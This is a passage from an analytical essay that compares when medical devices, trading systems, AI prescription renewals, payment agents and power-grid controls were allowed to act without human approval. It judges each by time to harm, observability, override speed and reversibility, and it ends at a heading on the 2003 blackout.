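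The hospital's physicist and the operator then worked out that the error appeared only when someone typed the correction quickly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) declared the machine defective in May 1986, but hospitals kept treating patients with temporary precautions, which included disabling the key operators used to go back and make corrections. The FDA and Canadian officials did not ask hospitals to stop routine use until February 1987, after the sixth accident. AECL's eventual repairs included hardware interlocks that did not depend on the software.

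Observability therefore required staff to notice that a patient had received an overdose, and somebody to recognise that the machine was at fault. The plan to learn from early mistakes depends on both. Radiation burns take days or weeks to develop, and a hospital that saw one strange injury had no easy way to find out about the others. *The Therac-25 Incidents*, a teaching summary, adds that the first safety analysis left out the software, although nearly all of the machine's safety depended on it, and that investigators at first looked only at the hardware.

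### Implantable defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors a patient's heart and treats a dangerously fast rhythm without human approval. It can deliver a short burst of rapid pacing, which the patient may not feel, or a shock. Surgeons first implanted one in a person in 1980. A patient whose heart stops pumping loses consciousness within seconds, and the chance of survival falls by roughly a tenth for every minute without a shock. If an ambulance takes eight minutes, most such patients die. The intervention window is negative, which is a reason to automate, as it is for the software that disconnects a hospital's server.

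The device can also do harm by acting when it shouldn't. Most wrong shocks happen because it mistakes a fast rhythm from the heart's upper chambers for a deadly one from the lower chambers. According to *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction*, fast upper-chamber rhythms caused more than 80% of the wrong shocks in the MADIT II trial, and patients who received wrong shocks had twice the risk of death. Patients with sicker hearts may both receive more shocks and die more often, so the doubled risk doesn't prove that shocks kill. But *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reviews evidence that shocks injure heart muscle.

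According to *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, doctors for years set implanted defibrillators to act fast, accepting extra wrong shocks because they feared that any delay would let a patient deteriorate and die. Arthur Moss and colleagues tested that belief in the MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012. They randomly assigned 1,500 patients, none of whom had yet had a life-threatening rhythm, to one of three settings and followed them for an average of 1.4 years.

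| Setting | Delay at 170–199 beats a minute | Delay at 200 or more | Patients with wrong therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 20% | 34 of 514 (6.6%) |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 4% | 16 of 500 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds, or 2.5 seconds from 250 | 5% | 21 of 486 (4.3%) |

Both slower settings cut wrong therapy by about three-quarters or more. Compared with the conventional setting, the high-rate setting also cut the risk of death by 55%, or about one fewer death for every 29 patients. The fall in deaths with the delayed setting could have been due to chance (p = 0.06). Deaths were not the trial's main outcome and there were only 71, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Most of the therapy patients avoided was pacing rather than shocks, which makes it harder to say why fewer of them died.

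Therapy for dangerous rhythms also became less common, falling from 22% of patients to 9% with the high-rate setting and 6% with the delayed one. Many of these rhythms must have ended on their own while the device waited. Patients with either setting did not faint significantly more often. In a registry of more than 500 patients, devices used an even higher threshold and treated only rhythms above 220 beats a minute. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reports that nobody attributed a death in the registry to this setting.

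Doctors had therefore overestimated the harm of waiting a few seconds. They had good reason to let the device act without a person, because no one could arrive in time, but they had used the same urgency to justify a device that acted almost at once. By 2026, *Temporal trends in the primary prevention of implantable cardioverter-defibrillator selection* described higher heart-rate thresholds and longer delays as current practice. A doctor still chooses the heart rates, delays and treatments beforehand, so the device acts alone only within those limits.

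### Automated insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin damages their blood vessels over years and can cause *ketoacidosis*, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, within hours. Too much can make them confused or unconscious within an hour or so, and occasionally kills them.

Tandem's Control-IQ, a widely used system, links an insulin pump to a glucose sensor under the skin. The sensor sends a reading every five minutes, and the software predicts the glucose level half an hour ahead. If it predicts a low level, the pump reduces or stops the steady flow of insulin. If it predicts a high level, the pump increases the flow and can add a correction dose, at most once an hour. Engineers call this a closed loop because the next reading reflects these changes.

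Tandem automated its insulin pumps in two steps. *Control-IQ Technology Positively Impacts Patient Reported Outcome Measures and Glycemic Control* explains that the company's earlier system, Basal-IQ, could only suspend insulin when it predicted low glucose. A mistaken suspension raises glucose slowly, and the patient can correct it with more insulin. A mistaken extra dose works faster and nobody can remove it, so the company automated suspension first.

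Patients still have to tell Control-IQ about meals, because food can raise glucose faster than injected insulin lowers it, and a system that waits for the rise will respond too late. Systems that need this input are called *hybrid* closed loops. *Fully automated closed-loop insulin delivery in adults with type 2 diabetes* (Daly, Boughton and colleagues, 2023) tested a fully closed loop for eight weeks in 26 adults, who spent about 66% of the time in the target range, compared with 32% on their usual treatment. Most people with type 2 diabetes still make some insulin, so their glucose tends to be less volatile than in type 1.

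In an invented example, a patient's glucose is 120 milligrams per decilitre and falling by 2 a minute after too large a dose. It will reach 54, a seriously low level, in 33 minutes. The sensor takes up to 5 minutes to register the fall, the patient takes 5 minutes to respond to the alarm, and sugar takes 15 minutes to work. The intervention window is 33 − 25 = 8 minutes. If the patient is asleep and takes 30 minutes to respond, the window is 33 − 50 = −17 minutes. With the loop, the pump can suspend insulin at the first warning even if nobody wakes up, although the insulin already under the skin keeps working for hours.

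If readings stop for about 20 minutes, Control-IQ stops adjusting and the pump returns to a preset flow. The patient then checks glucose and decides on doses, as they did before having the system. The preset flow is usually safe for hours, so the patient doesn't have to react instantly, as someone in a self-driving car might. These handbacks are also routine. *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology* (Breton and Kovatchev, 2021) covers 9,451 users and reports that the typical user's system was in automatic mode 94.2% of the time, which leaves about 84 minutes a day outside it.

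The best early evidence came from a six-month randomised trial that Sue Brown and colleagues published in 2019. It compared Control-IQ with a pump and sensor that were not linked in this way, in 168 people aged 14 or older. *New closed-loop insulin systems* reports that the share of time in the target range rose from 61% to 71% with Control-IQ, a gain of 2.4 hours a day, and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. Patients with Control-IQ also spent less time with low glucose, but one developed ketoacidosis after the tube that carries insulin into the body failed. The sensor measures only glucose and cannot detect whether insulin is getting in, so the software can respond to a blocked tube by ordering more insulin, which does not reach the patient either.

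Later trials found nearly the same result. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy*, combined seven randomised trials and found a gain of 11.75 percentage points, or about 2.8 hours a day, with similar effects by day and by night. It did not find a significant fall in low glucose during the day. Severe events are too rare to compare in trials of this size. *Improvement in Glucometric Outcomes After Control-IQ Initiation* summarises a trial of 102 children aged two to six. The 68 who used the system had two severe lows and one case of ketoacidosis, and the other 34 had one severe low, so the rate of severe lows was about 3% in both groups.

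### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah announced that an AI system from the company Doctronic would renew prescriptions for residents. State and federal law technically do not allow an AI program to do this. The Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that Utah had waived its own requirements and that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

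The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy comes close to stating the reversibility rule. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the greater the harm from a wrong answer, and the harder it is to undo, "the less willing we are to test it here".

A patient who wants a renewal proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photo with pharmacy records and asks about symptoms, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests. It can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a medicine or change a dose.

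The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lists 192 eligible medicines. They include contraceptives and common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, depression and asthma. According to the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

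The exclusions were less strict than they sound. The list originally included the barbiturate butalbital and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause a fatal rhythm. The state later removed both. The list also included chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure tablet for which the office's own memorandum proposed a blood test within 30 days of the first refill.

The agreement sets out three phases.

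| Phase | Original length | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | From then on | 5–10% of renewals each month |

A doctor is involved in renewals in phase 1. In the later phases, the system sends renewals to the pharmacy by itself. Pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor, and patients can ask for a doctor at any time. The system must also refer a case if it is too complex, if information conflicts, or if the patient may be having a problem with the medicine.

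#### What sets the stages

At first, when the system could move to the next phase depended only on the number of patients. Spread evenly over 192 medicines, 250 renewals would have given doctors one or two examples of each. The state has since changed the rule so that each group of medicines moves to phase 2 separately, after 250 renewals in that group and with the office's approval. However, the groups may not match the medicines' risks. The agreement's list sorts medicines into nine classes, mostly by the condition they treat. If the new groups follow those classes, aspirin is in the same group as apixaban, a powerful blood thinner.

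Even if doctors review 250 renewals in a group and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2%, because at that rate a set of 250 would still have none about one time in 20. At 1,000 renewals a month, that rate would mean up to 12 serious errors a month.

Severity and reversibility mattered more in choosing the medicines, and observability shaped the conditions attached to them. For apixaban and two similar drugs, the office's memorandum proposed questions about bleeding before each refill, a first supply of only 30 days, a doctor's visit at about day 90 and a review twice a year after that. For long-term prednisone, a steroid, it proposed a visit at day 60 and then every three months. These checks give someone a chance to notice slow damage before it becomes serious.

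Regular visits do little to prevent harm that happens quickly. Suppose a renewal goes out in phase 2, and a doctor takes a day to review it and another day to reach the patient. If the patient's kidneys are failing slowly and the tablets would become dangerous after ten days, the intervention window is eight days. But a patient on a blood thinner who started taking ibuprofen yesterday could bleed before the doctor calls, so the questions asked before the refill matter much more for that patient than the doctor's later review.

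#### Results and objections

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget reported that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors agreed with the system 91% of the time, but cautioned that the sample was small and that the reviewers were the company's own doctors. If the 91% refers to the recommended renewals, doctors disagreed with the system's decision to renew in six or seven of every 100 requests. In phase 2, those renewals would reach the pharmacy before a doctor saw them.

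A disagreement between the system and a reviewer is not necessarily an error. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides that officials prepared for the medical board, reported that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with one another, that it tended to be overcautious, and that most disagreements involved mild risks. Still, Utah's newer pilots in which AI can start a treatment, such as an acne cream, require at least 95% agreement, so 91% would not be enough. Two doctors also have to approve every prescription in the first stage of those pilots.

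An earlier state update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. It also reported that outside testers had found weaknesses someone could exploit, and that there was no robust evidence of benefit yet. Because a doctor approved every renewal, the absence of incidents mostly reflects how well the system and the doctor work together.

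In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board called for the state to suspend the programme immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical judgement, and that patients who refill without one may spend months or years on outdated treatment. The American College of Physicians similarly argued that a refill request may be when a doctor discovers that a patient is getting worse. Both objections are about observability, because a bad renewal usually looks like a good one and also removes a chance to notice other problems.

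The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) refused to suspend the programme, because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the worry about phase 1, but not about the phases in which doctors review renewals later or review only a sample. The AI office's memorandum makes a better argument by comparing the system with existing practice. Most states let pharmacists give an emergency refill without reaching the prescriber, and busy clinics often approve refills with little review. However, the office concedes that a pharmacist may know the patient, and that a patient's full medical history matters most in long-term illness.

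The memorandum also considers the harm of waiting, citing an estimate that links 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Many of those patients stop because of side effects, cost or forgetfulness, so faster renewals could prevent only some of the deaths. They might still greatly help a patient who cannot get an appointment for weeks.

The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and extending it required a new decision. That month, Vaidya (2026) reported in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that the state had approved three more pilots, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review.

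### Which decisions went to machines first

The scores below are judgements on the scale used for software, where 5 is safest. They apply to each system when no person approves its actions, so the Utah column refers to the later phases.

| Criterion | Therac-25 | Defibrillator | Insulin pump | Utah renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | 1: under a second | 1: seconds to minutes | 3: half an hour to several hours | 4: usually days to months |
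| Observability | 1: the display showed an underdose | 2: the device records events, but a doctor usually reads them later | 4: a reading every five minutes, with alarms | 2: often nobody measures the effect between visits |
| Override speed | 1: the dose ended before anyone could react | 1: the patient may be unconscious | 3: the pump stops at once, but injected insulin keeps working | 4: a pharmacist can refuse, or a doctor can call the patient |
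| Reversibility | 1: nobody can remove the dose | 1: a missed rhythm can kill, and a wrong shock can injure the heart | 3: sugar corrects most lows, but a severe one can kill | 3: the patient can stop the medicine, but a stroke may be permanent |

If a system must score at least 3 on every criterion, only the insulin pump passes. Utah's prescription renewals fail on observability, and would also fail on reversibility if they were scored only for blood thinners. The radiation machine and the defibrillator fail on every criterion yet came first, so reversibility explains the order poorly.

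The harm of waiting for a person explains more of the pattern. A patient whose heart has stopped pumping cannot wait for a doctor. A patient with diabetes could in principle make every dosing decision, but an insulin pump makes one every five minutes, or 288 a day, including while the patient sleeps. Most prescription renewals can wait a day, and the state kept a doctor involved in them at the start. The Therac-25 doesn't fit this explanation, because although only a machine can time a dose that lasts a fraction of a second, a hardware interlock could have delayed the beam until the turntable was in place without harming any patient.

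Technology also affected the order in which medicine let machines act on their own. Electronics could detect a racing heart in 1980, but automatic insulin dosing wasn't possible until glucose sensors were reliable, and Doctronic's system wasn't possible until AI could question a patient. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of technology from the effect of the harm of waiting.

Reversibility is better at explaining the limits people placed on the machines after deciding to use them. Tandem gave its pumps the ability to suspend insulin before the ability to add it, and Utah excluded some of the drugs for which mistakes are hardest to undo. MADIT-RIT adds a reason to measure the harm of waiting before basing decisions on it, since doctors had spent years avoiding a delay that turned out to be safer for patients.

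## Finance: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

Khan and Prithula rank financial harm among the easiest kinds of harm to repair, so a rule based on reversibility should make finance one of the first sectors where AI acts on its own. By 2010, programs were already making a large share of the trades in US stocks and futures with no person approving each order. Two accidents, in 2010 and 2012, show how fast such programs can lose money and how hard it can be to get it back. These programs followed fixed rules and contained nothing like the models in today's AI agents.

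### The crash of 6 May 2010

The US regulators for futures and shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. They published their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

At 2:32 p.m., with investors already nervous about European debt, an asset manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts, called E-Minis, follow the S&P 500 index of large US companies, so selling them would protect the manager if share prices fell. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, for which the manager used a mix of manual orders and programs that took account of price, had taken more than five hours.

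The program in effect treated heavy trading as a sign that there were many buyers. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs often hold what they buy for only seconds. They soon began selling too, largely to one another, which raised the volume without adding anyone who wanted to keep the contracts. According to CNN Money's (2010) summary of the findings, the program responded to the extra volume by selling more. If the market traded 50,000 contracts in one minute, the program aimed to sell 4,500 in the next. If traders then doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, it aimed to sell 9,000.

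By 2:45 the buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of their level that morning, and the price had fallen by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers calculated that the next trades could push the price too far and paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still enter, change and cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credits the pause with bringing buyers back. The company has an interest in that explanation, but the timing fits it.

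Individual shares had no such pause. Many firms had set their trading systems to stop when prices moved unusually fast, in case the data was wrong. That was prudent for each firm, but when many stopped at once, few buyers remained. Some sell orders then reached *stub quotes*, offers to buy at a cent or so that firms posted only because they had to quote some price. Shares in the consultancy Accenture, which normally cost about $40, briefly traded at a cent. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing about $1 trillion in market value, but most prices were close to normal again by 3 p.m.

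After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades made at least 60% above or below the share's 2:40 price. The agreement covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

### The dispute over the cause

The investigators said the large sale triggered the crash. CME Group objected that the sale made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and that more than half of it happened while the price was rising. The seller, the fund company Waddell & Reed, denied that its trading was disruptive, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. But the sale's share of the whole day's volume is weak evidence of its effect during the few minutes when almost all the buy orders disappeared.

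*The Flash Crash*, a study of detailed trading records from the futures exchange, concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash, although other people had blamed them. They traded on 6 May as they had on the three previous days, with small holdings and high volume. The study points instead to a large, brief imbalance between longer-term investors who wanted to sell and those who wanted to buy. If the traders' programs behaved the same way on those earlier days and nothing went wrong, their record on ordinary days was poor evidence of how a market that relied on them would cope with stress.

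In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with contributing to the flash crash by placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, which pushed prices down. He pleaded guilty the next year. However, he had switched off his program shortly before the steepest fall, so his orders probably explain only part of it. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, had already concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit.

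Nobody could have settled this dispute while prices were falling. The five-second pause worked anyway because it depended only on the price, so nobody needed to know the cause first.

### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces Knight's accident to Power Peg, code that the firm stopped using in 2003. Power Peg belonged to the system that split a customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It counted the shares traded and stopped once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the system and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. After the move, Power Peg would no longer stop when an order was complete, but this had no effect while nobody was using it.

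In July 2012 Knight prepared new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. Each order carried a *flag*, a yes-or-no marker that determined which code handled it. Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg, and meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time. From 27 July its technicians installed the new code in stages on the system's eight servers, but one technician missed a server, and nobody checked the work.

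Knight had a chance to catch the mistake before trading began. From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. If someone had read the first one after 10 minutes, then taken 30 minutes to find the missed server and 5 minutes to switch it off, the intervention window would have been 89 − 45 = 44 minutes.

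When the market opened, seven servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth kept buying and selling after the customers' orders were complete. Senior staff saw a large position building, but their monitoring tool raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technicians searched for the problem while the system kept trading.

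In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Returning to the previous version is often a sensible response to a bad release, but here the previous version contained the fault. Incoming orders still carried the flag that switched it on, so those seven servers began to make the same mistake.

Within about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. It lost more than $460 million.

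### What each minute cost

The loss averaged about $10.2 million a minute ($460 million ÷ 45 minutes). The unrecovered-loss formula gives 10.2 × 45 × 1 = $460 million. The unrecovered share is 1 because $460 million is what Knight lost after disposing of its positions. If we instead count the unwanted positions as the damage, they grew by about $148 million a minute, and Knight failed to recover about 7% of their value, which gives the same $460 million.

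Financial mistakes look reversible because a firm can almost always sell shares it did not want, at some price. But losing 7% of $6.65 billion still endangered Knight, which needed a rescue by outside investors within days and merged with another trading firm in 2013.

At the average rate, stopping after five minutes would have limited the loss to about $51 million. Knight's own limits could have stopped the trading much sooner. The unwanted positions built up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. At $148 million a minute, the account would have reached the limit in less than a second.

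Some of Knight's losses became other traders' gains, so society lost less than Knight did. But in 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half the trading, and some other investors who traded at those prices got a worse deal than they otherwise would have.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could also send mistaken orders, which limited the accident's usefulness as a warning.

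### How finance makes mistakes easier to undo

Exchanges and regulators have built several tools for limiting or reversing bad trades.

| Tool | When it acts | What it does | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade controls | Before an order reaches the exchange | Block orders that are too large, far from the market price or duplicates | Bad orders within the limits |
| Price limits and halts | During trading | Stop trades at extreme prices and give people time to think | Trades already made |
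| Cancellation | Minutes or hours later | Undoes trades at clearly mistaken prices | Trades closer to the normal price |
| Settlement delay | Until shares and money change hands | Leaves time to find and correct errors | A binding contract, unless both sides or the exchange agree to cancel it |

Only cancellation reverses a trade in the strict sense. The other tools reduce the number of trades that need reversing or make those trades easier to correct.

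Pre-trade controls come closest to an operating envelope. In November 2010, the SEC adopted a rule that requires brokers to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, or that look mistaken. Knight was subject to this rule when its accident happened, and it agreed to pay $12 million to settle the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). Its chief executive had signed a certificate in March 2012 that was supposed to confirm compliance, but the reviews behind it had never covered possible malfunctions in the order-routing system itself.

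Trading halts are now broader than the five-second pause of 2010. US share trading normally stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% or 13%, and it stops for the day if the index falls by 20%. A separate rule limits how far each share's price can move within a few minutes. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2020) describes similar limits for some stock-index futures, including a limit of 5% in either direction overnight.

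The market-wide halts took effect four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) concluded that they had worked as intended and seemed to calm the market, though the exchanges were assessing their own rules. Nobody can know what prices would have done without the halts, but each one gave people 15 minutes to react.

Trades now settle faster, which leaves less time to correct mistakes. In 2012, US buyers and sellers exchanged shares and money three business days after a trade, but since May 2024 they have done so after one. Regulators shortened the delay because either side might fail to pay while the other waited.

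### Where reversal stops

Most of Knight's trades stood. The exchanges cancelled trades only in the six of the 154 stocks whose prices had moved by at least 30%. A lower threshold would have saved Knight more money by taking it from people who had traded with Knight in good faith.

Cancelling a trade can hurt those people even when the price was plainly wrong. Suppose a share normally costs $40, and during a crash an investor buys 1,000 at $10 and sells them ten minutes later at $30. The exchange then cancels the purchase because $10 was 75% below normal, but the sale stands. The investor now owes 1,000 shares and has to buy them at $40, which turns a gain of $20,000 into a loss of $10,000.

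Frequent cancellations would also discourage people from buying in a crash, when buyers are most needed. CME Group therefore asked for uniform rules, set in advance, on when exchanges may cancel trades or adjust their prices. Adjusting the price is gentler than cancelling the trade. If the exchange had raised the investor's purchase price from $10 to $28, the investor would have made $2,000 by selling the shares at $30.

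An instant bank transfer is harder to reverse than a mistaken trade. Under European Union rules, the recipient of an instant euro payment must get the money within ten seconds, so a person who notices a mistake a minute later is too late to stop it. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient may refuse or may have spent it. In Britain, a rule that took effect in October 2024 made banks reimburse most people whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000. This compensates the victim but usually doesn't recover the original payment from the criminal. The rule was written for fraud, and it is unclear whether it would help a customer whose AI agent paid the wrong company.

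### AI agents that trade

Regulators' concern about AI trading grew quickly between 2025 and 2026. *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk* (Commons) reported that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament in October 2025 that the Bank saw no systemic risk yet from AI in financial markets. According to *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026), Hall warned in November 2026 that trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers.

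Firms were still cautious. In *Agents of change*, a June speech, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, cited evidence that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported a survey by the Bank and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Of the firms that completed the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Agents could act within set restrictions at 46% of those firms, with conditional autonomy at 22%, and with broad autonomy at only 2%. The figures add up to more than 100% because one firm can have several kinds of agent. The figures do not show how much money the agents could move, so the 2% could matter more than it seems if it includes large traders.

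The main new worry is that many firms' agents might act alike. Suppose ten funds each have an agent with a 5% chance of misreading some piece of news and selling heavily. If the agents err independently, the chance that at least five of them sell at once is about one in 16,000. If all ten run on the same model and always err together, the chance is one in 20. Each agent is equally reliable in both cases, and each sale may stay within its own fund's limits, so a fund that checked only its own trades would notice nothing unusual. Business Quarter reported that the Financial Policy Committee thinks such problems could arise even when every agent does what its firm intended.

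The 2010 crash is a partial precedent, since many firms' programs stopped buying within minutes of one another. The firms had designed those programs separately, but the programs reacted to the same price moves. Agents built on a few shared models might react alike to a wider range of events, including news stories and rumours. But firms give their agents different instructions, data and goals, which could make them act less alike, and nobody yet knows which effect is stronger.

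Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reported that members of parliament criticised regulators in January 2026 for a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank of England rejected the criticism. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was testing for "herding", in which agents all move the same way. One test, Project Logos, puts AI agents in charge of portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden said the Bank hopes to learn which features of an agent's design cause herding, and whether developers could build public goals, such as a stable market, into the agents' aims. A simulation can identify risky designs, but it can't show how common they are among real firms.

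Breeden also raised the possibility of market-wide kill switches that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Popowicz (2026) reported in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* that the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for one in September. A halt like the one in 2010 stops buyers and sellers together and lets them return together, but a switch that disabled only AI agents could remove many of the buyers while everyone else kept selling, which is close to what happened to individual shares that afternoon.

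The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, has set out 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. According to Business Quarter, they cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. Better incident management would have helped Knight, but practices inside each firm do less about the risk of many firms' agents selling at once.

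### AI agents that pay

So far, shoppers have mostly used AI agents for recommendations and made the payments themselves. Breeden noted that technology companies, payment systems and shops are working to automate payment too, so that someone could tell an agent to restock the fridge. She thinks keeping a person in the loop for every action is unlikely to be realistic.

The unsolved problems mostly concern what happens after a mistake. Suppose an agent with permission to restock a fridge orders 40 litres of milk. The shop did nothing wrong, the bank carried out a valid instruction, and the customer never chose the milk. Breeden listed consent, disputes and liability among the questions that regulators and industry still have to answer. Business Quarter reported that some banks have restricted outside agents' access to customer accounts. PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic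 Finance* (2026) reported in October that the FCA was planning rules on how to identify agents, what authority customers can give them and who is accountable. Without a reliable record of what the customer authorised, a bank could not tell whether the agent had made a mistake or the customer had changed their mind.

Speed is a problem for payments too. The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) quoted the FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, as saying that the new risks come mainly from "the ability for something to be done at pace". The Financial Policy Committee worries that agents could move deposits quickly enough to leave banks and regulators less time to respond.

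Suppose a bank holds £1 billion in savings and can pay out £200 million at short notice. Customers with £300 million of those savings use agents that move money at the first sign of trouble. A false rumour could then leave the bank £100 million short within minutes. Any one customer could easily move the money back the next day, but by then the bank might have failed.

### Scoring trading and payments

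The scores below use the earlier scale, where 5 is safest, and again apply to AI acting without a person approving each action. Payments have two columns because card purchases are much easier to undo than instant transfers.

| Criterion | Share trading | Instant transfers | Card purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to harm | 1: Knight lost about $170,000 a second | 1: the money arrives within seconds | 3: goods often take a day or more to arrive |
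| Observability | 3: prices and positions are visible quickly, but their cause may not be | 3: the payer can see each payment, but a fraudulent one can look normal | 3: as for transfers |
| Override speed | 3: automatic limits act at once, but people may need many minutes | 1: the money has gone before the payer can react | 3: the buyer can often cancel before delivery |
| Reversibility | 2: most mistaken trades stand, though firms can sell unwanted shares | 2: recovery usually depends on the recipient | 4: the buyer can usually dispute a charge for weeks or months |

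If the minimum score is 3 on every criterion, only card purchases pass. By this rule, shopping agents should start with cards and get access to instant transfers later, if at all.

Trading fails on two criteria, yet programs have traded alone for decades, partly because a firm can limit its losses even if it can neither step in nor reverse a trade. A firm of Knight's size can afford an irreversible mistake if a $2 million limit automatically blocks further orders. Similarly, a household whose agent can spend at most £200 a month can't lose more than that each month, even if nobody ever recovers a payment. These limits protect the account holder, but they would not protect a bank from thousands of agents that all withdraw their owners' savings on the same afternoon, so the bank would also need a way to slow withdrawals.

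## Power grids: the blackouts of 2003 and 2025

Power plants have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it, so a grid operator cannot pause the system while people think, as a stock exchange can by stopping trading for five seconds. Engineers therefore automated many of the grid's fastest decisions decades ago. Two blackouts, in North America in 2003 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025, show where that automation helped and where it made things worse, though AI had no reported part in either.

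### How a grid stays in balance

The current on a grid alternates at a frequency of 50 cycles a second in Europe and 60 in North America. If customers use more power than the plants produce, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. If customers use less, it rises. Operators also have to keep the voltage within limits, which depends on *reactive power*, the part of the power that builds up electric and magnetic fields in equipment. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage.

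The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) explains the main safety rule, N-1, which requires that a grid always be able to survive the loss of its most important line or power plant. After such a loss, operators have at most 30 minutes to prepare the grid for the next one. Much faster equipment has to keep the grid running in the meantime. The table combines the task force's figures with figures for frequency control in Europe from FAU (2025), a German university.

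| Action | What it does | Timescale |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relay | Disconnects a line, transformer or generator when its readings look dangerous | Under 0.1 seconds, or 1 to 2 seconds for some backup settings |
| Frequency control | Changes the output of power plants when the frequency drifts | In Europe, starts within 2 seconds and finishes within 30 |
| Emergency disconnection | Cuts off preselected blocks of customers when frequency or voltage falls too far | Up to several seconds |
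| Automatic generation control | Adjusts plants to match demand and planned exchanges with neighbours | Seconds to minutes |
| Operators | Start plants, redirect power, or cut off customers by hand | Minutes |

Only the last row involves a person at the time. In the other four, engineers set limits beforehand, and each device acts alone within those limits. The rules are simple. In much of the north-eastern United States, for example, equipment cut off the first block of customers when the frequency fell to 59.3 cycles a second.

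### 14 August 2003

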